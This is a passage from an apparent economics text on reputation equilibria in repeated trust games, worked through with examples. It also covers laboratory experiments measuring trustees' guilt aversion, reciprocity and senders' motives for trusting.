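In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that the argument is fragile, because a small doubt about one player's type can change how people play most of a long game. They showed this in three papers, written in different combinations, two about firms that try to scare off competitors and one about the prisoner's dilemma. To apply their reasoning here, suppose that one trustee in ten is trustworthy, meaning that he shares whenever the sender goes In, and that the other nine are selfish. The sender knows these proportions but not her partner's type.

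### How much belief the sender needs

Let m be the sender's belief that her partner is trustworthy, and x the probability that a selfish trustee shares in the current round. Her probability of Share is then

q = m + (1 − m)x.

As in the one-shot game, she goes In if q is at least 1/2. If he keeps, she knows he is selfish and never trusts him again. If he shares, Bayes' rule raises her belief from m to m/q.

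In the last round a selfish trustee keeps, so q = m and she needs a belief of at least 1/2.

With two rounds left, a selfish trustee would like to share if that made the investor trust him in the last round. Suppose that m is below 1/2. If selfish trustees always shared, the investor would learn nothing from a Share. Her belief would stay below 1/2 and she would stay Out in the last round, so a selfish trustee would have given up 2 units for no benefit. If selfish trustees always kept, a Share would prove that the trustee was trustworthy, and she would go In. A selfish trustee would then earn 2 + 4 = 6 by sharing first and keeping afterwards, but only 4 + 1 = 5 by keeping immediately. Neither plan can be part of an equilibrium, so he must randomise. He is willing to do so only if the investor also randomises after a Share, which requires her belief to be exactly 1/2.

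For m/q to equal 1/2, q must be 2m. She goes In with two rounds left if 2m is at least 1/2, which means that m must be at least 1/4. With three rounds left, a Share has to raise her belief to 1/4, so q is 4m and she needs m to be at least 1/8. In general, with n rounds left, counting the current one, she trusts if

m ≥ (1/2)ⁿ.

If the trustor's belief that the trustee is trustworthy is already above the level she will need in the next round, a selfish trustee shares for certain. By sharing, he gives up 2 units now, but she will go In next round, when he can gain 3 units by keeping.

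In this equilibrium, she gains nothing from going In at a lower q to learn about her partner. When a Share raises her belief, it raises it only to the point where trusting again is no better than staying Out.

### Five rounds with a prior of one in ten

The table gives the equilibrium as long as the sender has always gone In and the trustee has always shared.

| Round | Belief she needs | Her belief | She goes In with probability | Selfish trustee shares with probability | q |
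|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/32 | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/10 | 1 | 7/9 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 3/7 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |

In round 1 her belief is 1/10, already above the 1/16 she will need in round 2. Selfish trustees therefore share for certain, so her belief stays at 1/10.

In round 2 a Share has to raise her belief to 1/8, so q is (1/10)/(1/8) = 4/5. Trustworthy trustees contribute 1/10 to q, so selfish trustees must contribute the other 7/10. Selfish trustees are 9/10 of the total, so each of them shares with probability 7/9.

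In round 3 her belief must double from 1/8 to 1/4, so q is 1/2 and x is (1/2 − 1/8)/(7/8) = 3/7. In round 4 it must double again to 1/2, so x is (1/2 − 1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. In round 5 selfish trustees keep.

From round 3 onwards the sender is indifferent, so her own payoffs don't determine how often she goes In. The trustee's payoffs do, because she has to leave him indifferent too. Let w be the probability that she goes In next round after a Share. If he keeps now, he gets 4, and then 1 next round. If he shares now, he gets 2, and we can value his next round as if he kept in it, which gives him 4w + (1 − w). All rounds after that pay him 1 on either plan. The two plans are equally good if

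4 + 1 = 2 + 1 + 3w,

so w is 2/3.

If she stays Out in round 3, she won't trust the trustee in any later round. He doesn't get to move, so her belief that he is trustworthy stays at 1/8, but it must be 1/4 for her to trust him in round 4. A trustworthy trustee can therefore lose her trust through no fault of his own.

A selfish trustee earns 9 on average in this equilibrium, compared with 5 if the sender knew his type. The sender earns 6.6, compared with 5. A trustworthy trustee earns about 8.4, but would earn 10 if the sender knew his type. As in the guilt model, secrecy helps the selfish trustee and hurts the one who shares.

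The number of uncertain rounds at the end depends on the prior and hardly at all on the length of the game. With a prior of 10%, selfish trustees always share until the last four rounds, whether the game has five rounds or a hundred. With a prior of 1% they always share until the last seven, and with 0.1% until the last ten. If the prior is zero, nobody trusts in any round. If everybody believed that one trustee in ten was trustworthy but none were, senders and selfish trustees would follow the same plans as if the belief were true.

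### The effect of changing the payoffs

The belief that the sender needs depends only on her own payoffs, and the probability w depends only on the trustee's. Suppose that Keep pays him T instead of 4. The same calculation gives

w = (T − 2)/(T − 1).

If T falls from 4 to 3, w falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Senders trust trustees less, and selfish trustees share as often as before, even though they have less to gain by keeping. This is because each player must randomise with probabilities that keep the other indifferent. Most people would probably expect a smaller temptation to make trustees more reliable and senders more willing to trust them.

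Wang and Ng (2015), in *Can Centralized Sanctioning Promote Trust in Social Dilemmas?*, solve the two-round game for general payoffs. With the minigame's payoffs, their formulas also give thresholds of 1/4 and 1/2 and a probability of 2/3. They divide longer games into a phase of stable trust, a phase of randomising and a phase with no trust. The stable-trust phase is longer when the prior is higher, there are more rounds or the sender has less to lose.

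The minigame also fixes the sender's stake, so she cannot test a trustee with a small amount first. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) study a game with several levels of trust and no fixed last round, where she can start small and raise the stake as the trustee proves reliable.

### A guilt-averse trustee as the trustworthy type

So far we have assumed that the trustworthy trustee shares. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2019), in *Belief-dependent preferences and reputation*, replace him with a trustee whose guilt sensitivity g is above 2. They define guilt round by round, so he compares what the sender gets in each round with what she expected when it began.

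Such a trustee always shares in their equilibrium. In the last round he does so for the same reason as in the one-shot guilt model, and in earlier rounds he also has the sender's future trust to lose. (As before, this requires forward induction if he was sure that she would stay Out.)

In their version, both players choose at the same time, and the sender learns what the trustee chose even if she stayed Out. The trustee can therefore keep building his reputation while she stays Out, and she can go In again later. Sharing costs him 2 units only if she goes In this round, and it gains him 3 only if she goes In next round. Once she starts to randomise, her probability of going In must fall by a third each round to keep him indifferent between sharing and not sharing.

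If the trustee keeps sharing, the overall chance of trust is the same as in the table's equilibrium, where the chance that the sender is still trusting him is 2/3 in round 3, 4/9 in round 4 and 8/27 in round 5. But here she makes a fresh random choice every round, so she can return after choosing Out, which she never does in the table's equilibrium. This version also has an equilibrium in which the first Out ends trust for good.

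### Tests with a lending game

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had subjects play an eight-round lending game. In each round a lender decided whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan then repaid or reneged. Most borrowers earned more by reneging, but each had a small chance of being assigned payoffs that made repaying better. This let the experimenters control the prior, which in an ordinary trust experiment depends on what subjects believe about one another.

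After subjects had played the eight-round game many times, their play roughly matched the equilibrium, in which borrowers who prefer to renege repay in early rounds and renege increasingly often later. But borrowers repaid more often, and kept repaying until later in the game, than the controlled prior implied. Camerer and Weigelt found that this would be rational if lenders privately added 0.17 to the probability that a borrower preferred to repay. They called the addition a "homemade" prior.

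An addition of that size would raise the prior in our five-round example from 0.10 to 0.27. Selfish trustees would then share for certain in the first three rounds instead of only the first, and senders would trust for certain in the first four.

Lenders plausibly brought such beliefs with them, since many trustees return money in one-shot games. But Camerer and Weigelt inferred the homemade prior from the same behaviour that it explains. Almost any delay in the collapse of trust would fit some prior, so the idea needs a test in which the prior stays fixed and something else changes.

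Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran such a test. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs they got similar results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Homemade priors can't explain this, because in our example a different prior changes when the randomising starts but not w, which depends only on the trustee's payoffs. Camerer and Weigelt's estimate of the homemade prior was also inconsistent with the estimates Ochs and Neral obtained from their own subjects.

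The theory therefore seems to describe the overall shape of play better than the reasons for it. People may lend less as the end approaches because they understand that a borrower has less reason to protect his reputation, without anyone choosing probabilities that keep the other player indifferent.

Choice frequencies alone cannot show whether individuals randomise. If two thirds of senders go In, each may be going In with probability 2/3, or two thirds may always go In and the rest never. In *An experimental study of the repeated trust game with incomplete information*, Anderhub, Güth and Engelmann (1999) therefore had participants choose explicit mixed strategies by stating the probability of each action. The trustworthy type was a robot that always rewarded trust, and every other trustee was a person who could exploit it. Participants played several repeated games with new partners, so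 the experiment could also show whether they learned. Using a robot fixes the trustworthy type's behaviour but doesn't remove homemade priors, because a sender may still think that some of the human trustees will share out of decency.

### A test with trustees' own guilt

For their 2019 experiment, Attanasi and colleagues recruited 320 economics students at Bocconi University in Milan, half as senders and half as trustees. They didn't assign anyone an artificial type, and they paid the students the minigame's payoffs in euros. Everyone played the game once, then four times with a new partner, and reported their beliefs before every round.

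To measure guilt, the experimenters asked trustees to imagine that the sender had chosen In and that they had kept all €4. Trustees then said how much they would give back for each guess the sender might have made about the percentage of trustees who would share. The experimenters classed a trustee as guilt-averse if this amount rose with the sender's guess, at least for guesses of 50% or more. Guilt-averse trustees were high-guilt if they would return at least €2 to a sender who had guessed 100%, and low-guilt otherwise. Of the 160 trustees, 58 were high-guilt, 18 were low-guilt, and 31 were selfish, meaning they would return nothing. Another 38 were "reciprocal", meaning they would return less when the sender's guess was higher. The other 15 fitted none of these patterns.

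For half of the pairs, the experimenters showed the trustee's answers to his partner before the four rounds began. The trustees did not know when they answered that they would later play with the person who saw the answers. For the other pairs, the answers stayed private or the trustees gave them only at the end. Low-guilt, selfish and reciprocal trustees behaved alike, so the table groups them as "other trustees".

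| | Answers shown to sender | Answers not shown |
|---|---|---|
| High-guilt trustees: In and Share in round 1 | 21 of 28 pairs | 10 of 30 pairs |
| High-guilt trustees: In and Share in all four rounds | 13 of 28 pairs | 0 of 30 pairs |
| Other trustees: shared in the one-shot game | 18% | 16% |
| Other trustees: shared in round 1 | 34% | 47% |
| Other trustees: In and Share in round 4 | 0 of 44 pairs | 3 of 43 pairs |

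Some of these results fit the reputation model well. Without disclosure, the other trustees shared about three times as often in round 1 of the repeated game as in the one-shot game, although their tastes had presumably not changed. By round 4, almost none of their pairs were cooperating. Disclosure also had a large effect on pairs with a high-guilt trustee. On average, senders who saw high-guilt answers guessed that 60% of trustees would share in round 1, while those who saw other answers guessed 41%. This gap probably understates the effect on trust, because the guesses covered all ten trustees in the session, not just the sender's partner.

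Disclosure should also have removed the other trustees' reason to build a reputation, but the evidence for this is weaker. They shared less in round 1 when senders had seen their answers (34% versus 47%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Among those who had kept in the one-shot game and then switched to sharing, the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Some trustees seem to have tried to look trustworthy even though the sender had already seen evidence that they were not.

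The levels of cooperation fit the model much less well. About 40% of the classifiable trustees were high-guilt. If everyone starts from a prior of 0.4, or any other between 1/4 and 1/2, the model predicts that every trustee will share in the first two rounds and that two thirds of the pairs with a high-guilt trustee will cooperate to the end. Without disclosure, fewer than half of the other trustees shared in round 1, and none of the 30 pairs with a high-guilt trustee cooperated throughout. Only 15 of 73 senders went In in the last round.

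One likely reason is that senders did not share a prior. A sender who thinks that hardly any trustees feel guilt stays Out from the start, and her partner may then see little point in sharing. The label "high-guilt" is also broader in the experiment than in the model, because it includes trustees with g between 1 and 2, who share in the last round only if they think the sender was confident they would. Even with disclosure, the number of high-guilt pairs that cooperated fell to 14 of 28 in round 4, although the model predicts that all of them cooperate in that round.

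Trust thus collapsed earlier than the theory implies in Milan, and later than it implies in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment. Experience may partly explain the difference, since Camerer and Weigelt's subjects played the whole eight-round game many times and could learn how long borrowers usually kept repaying, while the students in Milan played their four-round game only once.

Of the two equilibria, the one in which the first Out ends trust for good describes the experiment's senders less well. On 77 occasions a sender stayed Out and then learned that her partner had chosen Share, and her next choice was In on 24 of them (31%). In that equilibrium, a sender would never choose In after Out. She could not do so in the five-round example either, but there she learns nothing after Out.

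The model also predicts that high-guilt trustees will need a lower estimate of the sender's expectations to share in early rounds, because they then have a reputation to protect as well as guilt to avoid. Attanasi and colleagues found little support for this. With disclosure, trustees who shared in round 1 did have lower estimates than those who shared later, but there was no significant change after that. Without disclosure, the estimates did not differ significantly from one round to the next.

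### Why early sharing is a poor guide to type

In the five-round example, a researcher who counted everyone who shares as trustworthy would greatly overestimate the number of trustworthy trustees. Suppose that ten of 100 trustees are trustworthy and that, by chance, no sender withholds trust from a trustee who has always shared.

| After round | Trustees who have always shared | Share of them who are trustworthy |
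|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 80 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 100% |

All 100 trustees share in round 1, so no one can infer a trustee's type from that round. Even after three rounds, three quarters of the trustees who have always shared are selfish.

Using the number of rounds each trustee shared as a measure of prosociality leads to a different mistake. Of the 90 selfish trustees, 20 first keep in round 2, 40 in round 3, 20 in round 4 and 10 in round 5. This measure would rate the last group as much more prosocial than the first, but all 90 have identical preferences and differ only in how their random choices turned out.

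Selfish trustees share less and less often, but the overall rate of sharing doesn't show this either. Among trustees who are still trusted, it is one half in each of rounds 3, 4 and 5, because those who keep the money drop out of the data. A stable population in which half the people are fair would produce the same rate.

Last-round choices are more informative because a selfish trustee has nothing to gain by sharing. But senders withhold trust at random, so only about six of 100 pairs reach round 5 with trust intact, and only about three of those six trustees share. A researcher who counted those three would conclude that 3% of trustees are trustworthy, when the true figure is 10%.

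The Milan data show the same problem. Without disclosure, 47% of the trustees outside the high-guilt group shared in round 1, and a researcher who had only that round would have mistaken them for trustworthy. The researcher would also have had trouble detecting guilt, which involves checking whether trustees' choices are linked to their estimates of the sender's expectations. That association was only 0.29 in round 1 (where 1 is perfect) and not statistically significant, compared with 0.71 in the one-shot game and 0.84 in round 4.

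The simplest remedy is to have people play once with a stranger before the repeated game, as Attanasi and colleagues did, and to infer their types from that choice. If only repeated play is available, the statistical model has to account for players planning ahead, as Hula and colleagues' model of ten-round play does. Otherwise researchers will mistake what a trustee did to be trusted again for a sign of his character.

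## Measuring trustees' types and revealing them

A researcher can learn little about a trustee's motives from a single choice between Share and Keep. Someone who shares may dislike having more than the sender, feel guilty about letting her down, or want to repay her for taking a risk. To tell these motives apart, the researcher has to change either the payoffs or the sender's expectations while keeping the other fixed.

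### Asking what trustees would pay back

The most direct way to measure trustees' types is to ask them. Attanasi and colleagues gave the trustees in their one-shot experiment the same questionnaire they used for the repeated game. Each trustee stated how much of the €4 he would pay back if he had kept it all, for each of eleven guesses the sender might have made, from 0% to 100%.

The money is the same in all eleven rows, so a trustee who cares only about how it is divided should write the same amount in each. Guilt makes the amounts rise with the sender's guess. Reciprocity, the wish to return kindness, makes them fall, because choosing In is kinder when the sender expects less back. One trustee would have returned all €4 to a sender who expected nothing back, but nothing to one who was certain he would share. He explained that the first had made him "a great gift", while the second had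 acted in her own interest.

| Payback as the sender's guess rises | Likely motive | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Guilt | 88 (55%) |
| Falls, then rises | Reciprocity at low guesses, guilt at high ones | 8 (5%) |
| Falls | Reciprocity | 26 (16%) |
| Stays at one positive amount | Dislike of inequality | 14 (9%) |
| Always zero | Selfishness | 24 (15%) |

The answers of 22 of the 160 trustees fitted none of these patterns, and Attanasi and colleagues assigned each to the closest one.

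The method assumes that people know what they would do and report it honestly, although they never have to pay the amounts they state. The comments and choices that Attanasi and colleagues published give some reason to doubt this. One trustee said he would pay back €3 to a sender who had been certain he would share, but commented that "it is an amount that I will never give". Six of the 80 trustees whose answers the experimenters disclosed said they would pay back exactly what the sender had expected to earn, as an extremely guilt-averse person would, but only two of the six had shared when they first played the game.

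Trustees may also show a rising pattern for reasons other than guilt. One trustee with this pattern described his answers as "purely casual". Another said that a sender with low expectations had played badly by going In and deserved nothing back. He was rewarding good judgement, but the questionnaire classed him as guilt-averse.

### Hiding the multiplier

Another method infers motives from choices that affect what people earn. In the ordinary investment game, a trustee who returns half of what he received may be dividing the money fairly or giving the sender what she expected. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* (van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with students in Nijmegen that used the hidden multiplier trust game to separate these two motives. The sender has 10 tokens and believes that the experimenter will quadruple whatever she passes.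 The trustee knows that the true multiplier is sometimes two or six, and that the sender does not know this.

Suppose she passes all 10 tokens and expects back half of the 40 she thinks he received. The table shows what four types of trustee would return and the approximate share of each type in an earlier study that used the same game.

| Type | Receives 20 | Receives 40 | Receives 60 | Share of trustees |
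|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Guilt-averse | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| Opportunist | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40% |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The opportunist follows whichever principle costs him less. He splits the money equally when there is little of it and gives the sender only what she expected when there is a lot. All types except the greedy one behave the same way when the multiplier is four, so researchers could not have told them apart using the ordinary game.

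Van Baar and colleagues estimate each person's type with a utility function. If θ is again the weight on the social part of utility, it has the form

(1 − θ) · money − θ · min(guilt + φ, inequality − φ).

Here guilt measures how far the return is from what the sender expected, and inequality measures how far the final division is from an equal one. At φ = 0 the trustee counts only the smaller of the two, which makes him an opportunist. A large positive φ makes him inequality-averse, and a large negative φ makes him guilt-averse. A trustee with θ near zero keeps everything.

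In the first of two new studies, students played 80 rounds with multipliers of two, four and six, and 80 with multipliers of four, six and eight. Their estimated θ was almost the same in both sets (a correlation of 0.95), and φ was fairly stable (0.66). The second study tested whether the original design had drawn attention to money rather than expectations. The true multiplier was always four, but the sender's mistaken belief about it varied. Guilt aversion was somewhat more common than in the first study, and inequality aversion was about as common. The students' own accounts of their decisions mostly agreed with their estimated types, but φ was unrelated to their scores on a standard guilt questionnaire, which asks mainly about past misdeeds and not about disappointing a partner.

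The estimates rest on the assumption that every trustee thinks the sender expects half. A guilt-averse trustee who thought the sender expected a third would return about 13 tokens each time, and the estimates would overstate his greed. The game also cannot distinguish guilt from a wish to look fair. The sender believes the trustee received 40 tokens, so a trustee who cared only about appearances would return 20 whatever the true multiplier was.

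The questionnaire classifies 55% of trustees as guilt-averse, but the hidden multiplier game classifies only 10% that way. Much of this gap may arise because the questionnaire can't distinguish opportunists from guilt-averse trustees. In the questionnaire, the sender never expects more than €2, which is an equal share of the €4, so paying her what she expects never costs the trustee more than an equal split. An opportunist would therefore pay that amount in every row, just as a guilt-averse trustee would. In the hidden multiplier game, the two groups together make up about half of all trustees, close to the questionnaire's figure.

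This does not explain why so many more trustees are classified as inequality-averse in the game (40% against 9%). Asking someone for eleven answers, one for each guess, may suggest that the guess should matter.

### Fitting types to ten rounds of play

Repeated games provide more choices per person, but a selfish trustee may share to protect his reputation. Ray and colleagues (2008) dealt with this by fitting a model of how both players reason, and Hula and colleagues developed the approach in 2015 and 2018. In the 2018 model, a trustee's dislike of being ahead (β) can be 0, 0.4 or 1. The researcher calculates how likely each type would be to make the trustee's choices, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable type.

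A simplified example without reputation shows how well this can work. Suppose both players start with $10 and the sender passes $5. The trustee either keeps all $15 or returns $10, which leaves the players equal. Keeping is worth 10 − 20β more to him than returning, so the difference is 10, 2 or −10 for the three types. If people always chose the better option, one unexpected choice would rule a type out completely. The models therefore add some randomness, so that an option becomes more likely as its utility rises. One such rule makes the probability of returning the money

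1 / (1 + exp(0.2 · (10 − 20β))).

The table shows how often a researcher would correctly identify each type from several independent decisions of this kind, if she initially considered the three types equally likely.

| Trustee's β | Chance that he returns $10 | Identified after 2 decisions | Identified after 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 78% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 48% | 78% |
| 1 | 88% | 78% | 98% |

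The middle type is the hardest to identify, and an estimate of 0.4 is the hardest to interpret. Someone who decided all ten cases by tossing a coin would have a 77% chance of being placed in the middle group. Such an estimate may therefore mean either a mild dislike of being ahead or no consistent preference.

Ten rounds with the same partner are less informative about a trustee's type than ten separate decisions. The previous section showed that early sharing is a poor guide to type, so the estimate of β depends mostly on the later rounds.

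The fitted models also limit how deeply players reason about each other. A player at the lowest level does not consider how her partner reasons about her. A player one level up assumes that her partner is at the lowest level, and so on. Players may also plan only a few rounds ahead. As a result, their beliefs about each other can be wrong, whereas in equilibrium each player correctly anticipates the other's plan. The models can therefore describe pairs whose cooperation collapses earlier or later than it would in equilibrium.

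When researchers fit a model to trustees' choices, different parameters can explain the same behaviour. For example, a selfish trustee who plans far ahead and a fair-minded one who does not plan at all will both share in the early rounds. Researchers can check for this problem by simulating players with known parameters and seeing whether the fitting procedure recovers them. If it does, the data could separate the types provided the model is right, but real people may reason differently.

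### What should change when the sender knows the type

If the experimenter shows the sender what he has learned about her trustee, he can test whether trustees care about her expectations at all.

If a trustee cares only about how the money is divided, disclosing his type to the sender should not change his choice. His choice matters only if she goes In, and the payoffs he then chooses between are the same whatever she knows about him.

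Disclosure can change the choice of a trustee with guilt or reciprocity, because it changes b, his estimate of how likely she thought he was to share. Attanasi and colleagues combine the two motives in one utility function. Money m is worth ln(1 + m) to the trustee, and guilt grows with the square of the sender's disappointment, so values of g here are not comparable with those in the earlier sections. If ρ is his sensitivity to kindness, he shares when

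g · b² + ρ · (3 − 2b) > ln(5/3) ≈ 0.51.

The right-hand side is the extra utility from having €4 instead of €2. The first term on the left is the guilt the trustee avoids by sharing, and it grows with b. The second term is the satisfaction of repaying the sender's kindness, which shrinks as b rises because a sender who expected more was giving up less.

Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of hidden and known guilt, that b is 0.75 when the trustee's type is private and 1 when both players know it and settle on trust.

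| Trustee | Left-hand side at b = 0.75 | Left-hand side at b = 1 | Effect of raising b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (g = 0, ρ = 0) | 0 | 0 | Keeps either way |
| Moderate guilt (g = 0.8, ρ = 0) | 0.45 | 0.80 | Switches to Share |
| Strong guilt (g = 3, ρ = 0) | 1.69 | 3.00 | Shares either way |
| Moderate reciprocity (g = 0, ρ = 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.40 | Switches to Keep |

Only the moderate types change their choices, with guilt leading them to share more and reciprocity leading them to share less. Guilt seems to be the more common motive, so Attanasi and colleagues predicted that disclosure would increase sharing overall.

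They also predicted that when types are private and the experimenter matches people at random, a sender's choice cannot depend on her partner's type. If 35% of senders go In and 70% of trustees keep, about a quarter of all pairs (35% × 70%) should end in betrayed trust. If senders know their partners' types, they should go In only with trustees who will share, and betrayal should almost disappear. But this would also be true if trustees cared only about how the money was divided, so only the trustees' choices can distinguish the two theories.

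### The disclosure experiment

Attanasi and colleagues ran this test with 320 economics students at Bocconi University, half of them senders and half trustees. Everyone played the minigame for euros twice, with a different partner each time, and learned the first result only at the end. In both games trustees chose Share or Keep without seeing the sender's move. Before choosing, senders guessed what percentage of the ten trustees in their session would share, and each trustee guessed his own sender's answer.

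The treatments differed in what happened between the two games. Eighty students went straight to the second game. In another group of 80, trustees filled in the payback questionnaire, knowing that nobody else would see their answers. In the remaining group of 160, the experimenters showed each trustee's answers to the sender he would play with in the second game. They then told both players that the sender had seen the answers and that the two would now play together.

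Attanasi and colleagues estimated g and ρ for each trustee from his answers. They disclosed the answers of 80 trustees and predicted that 35 of them would share if the sender knew their type. All 35 were mainly guilt-averse, and the researchers call them high-guilt. They call another 37 low-guilt, though most of those were selfish, reciprocal or averse to inequality. The estimates for the other eight were too imprecise to classify them.

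The table gives counts from the published data. The first column matches each sender with the trustee she would meet in the second game, since at that stage she knew nothing about any trustee.

| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who went In, high-guilt partner | 11 of 35 (31%) | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Senders who went In, low-guilt partner | 14 of 37 (38%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
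| High-guilt trustees who shared | 15 of 35 (43%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Low-guilt trustees who shared | 6 of 37 (16%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |

Senders used the information. Trust in high-guilt trustees more than doubled, and was far higher than in the second game of the two groups without disclosure, where only about one sender in eight trusted a high-guilt trustee. Trust in low-guilt trustees fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Senders who went In after seeing a high-guilt partner's answers earned €1.36 on average, more than the €1 for staying Out. Those who went In with a low-guilt partner earned €0.25.

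Betrayal became less common after disclosure. Before disclosure, 20 of the 28 senders who went In (71%) would have met a trustee who kept the money. Afterward, 17 of 35 (49%) did. The rate fell mostly because the number of pairs that reached In and Share rose from 8 to 18.

The equilibrium predictions matched both players' choices in 42 of the 72 classified pairs, or 58%. Attanasi and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected from random guessing. Predicting Out and Keep for every pair is a harder standard to beat, since it would have been right 43% of the time.

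### Did trustees respond to what senders expected?

The evidence from trustees' choices is weaker. After disclosure, 12 high-guilt trustees switched to Share and six switched away from it, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.157). High-guilt trustees shared 23 percentage points more often in the groups with disclosure than in those without it, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Low-guilt trustees hardly changed their choices, as predicted.

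The effect looks somewhat larger in a comparison with the group that saw no questionnaire before the second game. In both groups, 27.5% of all trustees shared in the first game. In the second, sharing fell to 15% in the group without a questionnaire (6 of 40) and rose to 34% in the group with disclosure (27 of 80). Some of the high-guilt trustees might therefore have stopped sharing if the experimenters had disclosed nothing. But nine of the 40 trustees without a questionnaire changed their choice, so choices varied a good deal between games for no obvious reason.

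Most of the increase in sharing also came from trustees whose choices, according to the theory, disclosure should not have changed. The estimates for 23 of the 35 high-guilt trustees implied that they would share with or without disclosure. Only 10 of these 23 shared before disclosure and 14 shared afterwards, which accounts for four of the six additional sharers.

Attanasi and colleagues think such trustees often failed to share because they underestimated what senders expected. Without disclosure, only 43% of the trustees who predicted In estimated the sender's expectation at one half or more, the least a selfish sender must expect to go In. Of those who did and whose type implied sharing, 88% shared. After disclosure, high-guilt trustees' estimates rose by 20 percentage points on average, which was clearly significant, so disclosure may have increased sharing by correcting low estimates.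 But low estimates probably don't explain everything, because many of these trustees gave answers that imply extreme guilt aversion, and someone that guilt-averse should share unless he thinks the sender expected almost nothing.

The data show little sign that guilt-prone trustees simply assume senders expect more, the complication raised earlier. Without disclosure, trustees' estimates of what senders expected were almost unrelated to their own types (a correlation of 0.07).

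Attanasi and colleagues also tried to explain the results without belief-dependent preferences. If trustees cared only about the division of money, differences between a person's eleven answers would be noise, and his average payback would be the best measure of his generosity. Without disclosure, this average was almost unrelated to whether he shared (0.09). With disclosure, the association was 0.26, compared with 0.52 for the measure based on g and ρ. This is stronger evidence that expectations matter than the small change in trustees' choices is.

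### Objections to the experiment

Filling in a questionnaire about guilt might make people behave more guiltily. The experiment included the group with undisclosed questionnaires to check for this, and that group did not behave significantly differently from the group without a questionnaire. Trustees also gave similar answers whether they answered in the middle of the experiment or only at the end.

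Trustees might also have exaggerated their decency to attract trust. According to the instructions that Attanasi and colleagues published, trustees knew that a randomly chosen sender would see their answers, but not that they would play with her afterwards. They therefore had no obvious reason to mislead her, although they knew the experiment had a third phase and could have guessed its purpose.

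As a further check, the experimenters collected the completed forms and asked the same questions again in private at the end. Only three of the 80 trustees in the disclosure group changed their answers substantially. This is not conclusive, because people like to be consistent and may repeat an exaggeration. The mix of types was also about the same whether or not trustees expected a sender to see their answers, which is more reassuring.

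Disclosure also doesn't make the trustee's type fully common knowledge. Both players knew that the sender had seen his answers, and she had copied them out by hand to make sure she paid attention. But she still had to work out from eleven hypothetical payments what he would do in the game. If disclosure had worked perfectly, senders with high-guilt partners would have been certain of Share and those with low-guilt partners certain of Keep. Their average guesses for the chance of Share were 50% and 22%. As in the repeated game, these guesses covered all ten trustees in the session, so they probably understate the difference. Even so, ten of the 35 senders with a high-guilt partner stayed Out. Attanasi and colleagues claim only that disclosure approximates a game with known types, and the remaining betrayals could have occurred because disclosure was imperfect or because the types were measured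 with error.

The controls don't rule out another explanation for the increase in sharing. A trustee who has told his sender that he would pay her back may feel that he has made something like a promise. He might then share to avoid looking like a hypocrite, even if he does not care what she expects. To rule this out, an experimenter could show the sender the trustee's answers without telling him, or tell him that she had seen them when she had not, though the second option would mean deceiving him.

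### Trustees who would rather not know

All these methods either show the trustee the sender's expectations or fill them in for him. Outside the laboratory, he can often choose whether to learn them. Rimbaud and Soldà (2024), in *Avoiding the cost of your conscience*, model how people with belief-dependent preferences decide what to learn about others' expectations. They use an online experiment with a modified trust game to test whether people make this decision in a self-serving way.

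Under the simple guilt formula from earlier, a trustee has no reason to avoid the information. Suppose that g = 1.5 in the minigame and the sender's q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Without further information, the trustee expects q to be 0.7, so Keep is worth 4 − 3 × 0.7 = 1.9 to him, and he shares because that is worth 2. If he can find out q, he keeps when it is 0.5 and gets 2.5, and he shares when it is 0.9 and gets 2. His average is then 2.25, which is more than the 2 he gets without the information.

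The trustee would prefer not to know q only if that let him believe something convenient. If he could assume that q was 0.5 whenever he had not asked, Keep would always feel worth 2.5 to him, and asking could only make him worse off. A trustee like this might report strong guilt on the questionnaire, where every row states what the sender expected, and still keep the money whenever he could avoid finding out.

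## Testing what makes senders trust

A sender's choice is as hard to interpret as a trustee's. When she chooses In, she may expect a profit, want the trustee to have money, feel that she ought to trust people, or not mind the risk. Experimenters have tried to separate these motives by changing one feature of the game at a time.

### What each motive predicts

An experimenter can take away the trustee's power to return money, tell senders the true share of trustees who return it, or replace the trustee with a lottery that has the same payoffs and odds. The table shows how each change should affect a sender who goes In more readily than others because of one trait.

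| Her trait | Nothing can come back | Everyone knows the true q | A lottery replaces the trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about trustees | She sends nothing | She chooses as a pessimist would | She chooses as a pessimist would |
| Concern for the trustee's payoff | She may still send | She still goes In more readily | No change, if the lottery also pays someone else |
| Feeling that she ought to trust | She sends nothing | She still goes In more readily | She chooses as others do |
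| Tolerance of risk | She sends nothing | She still goes In more readily | She still gambles more readily |
| Indifference to betrayal | She sends nothing | She still goes In more readily | She chooses as others do |

A sender who feels she ought to trust people has no reason to send when the receiver can't return anything, because she has nobody to trust. The sender in the double game still has a reason to send, because her social payoff rewards sending itself.

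### Giving when nothing can come back

In *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, Cox (2004) had 32 pairs of people at the University of Arizona play Berg and colleagues' investment game. Another 30 pairs played a version in which the second player could not return any money.

| | Trustee can return money | Nothing can come back |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent | $5.97 | $3.63 |
| Senders who sent something | 26 of 32 (81%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
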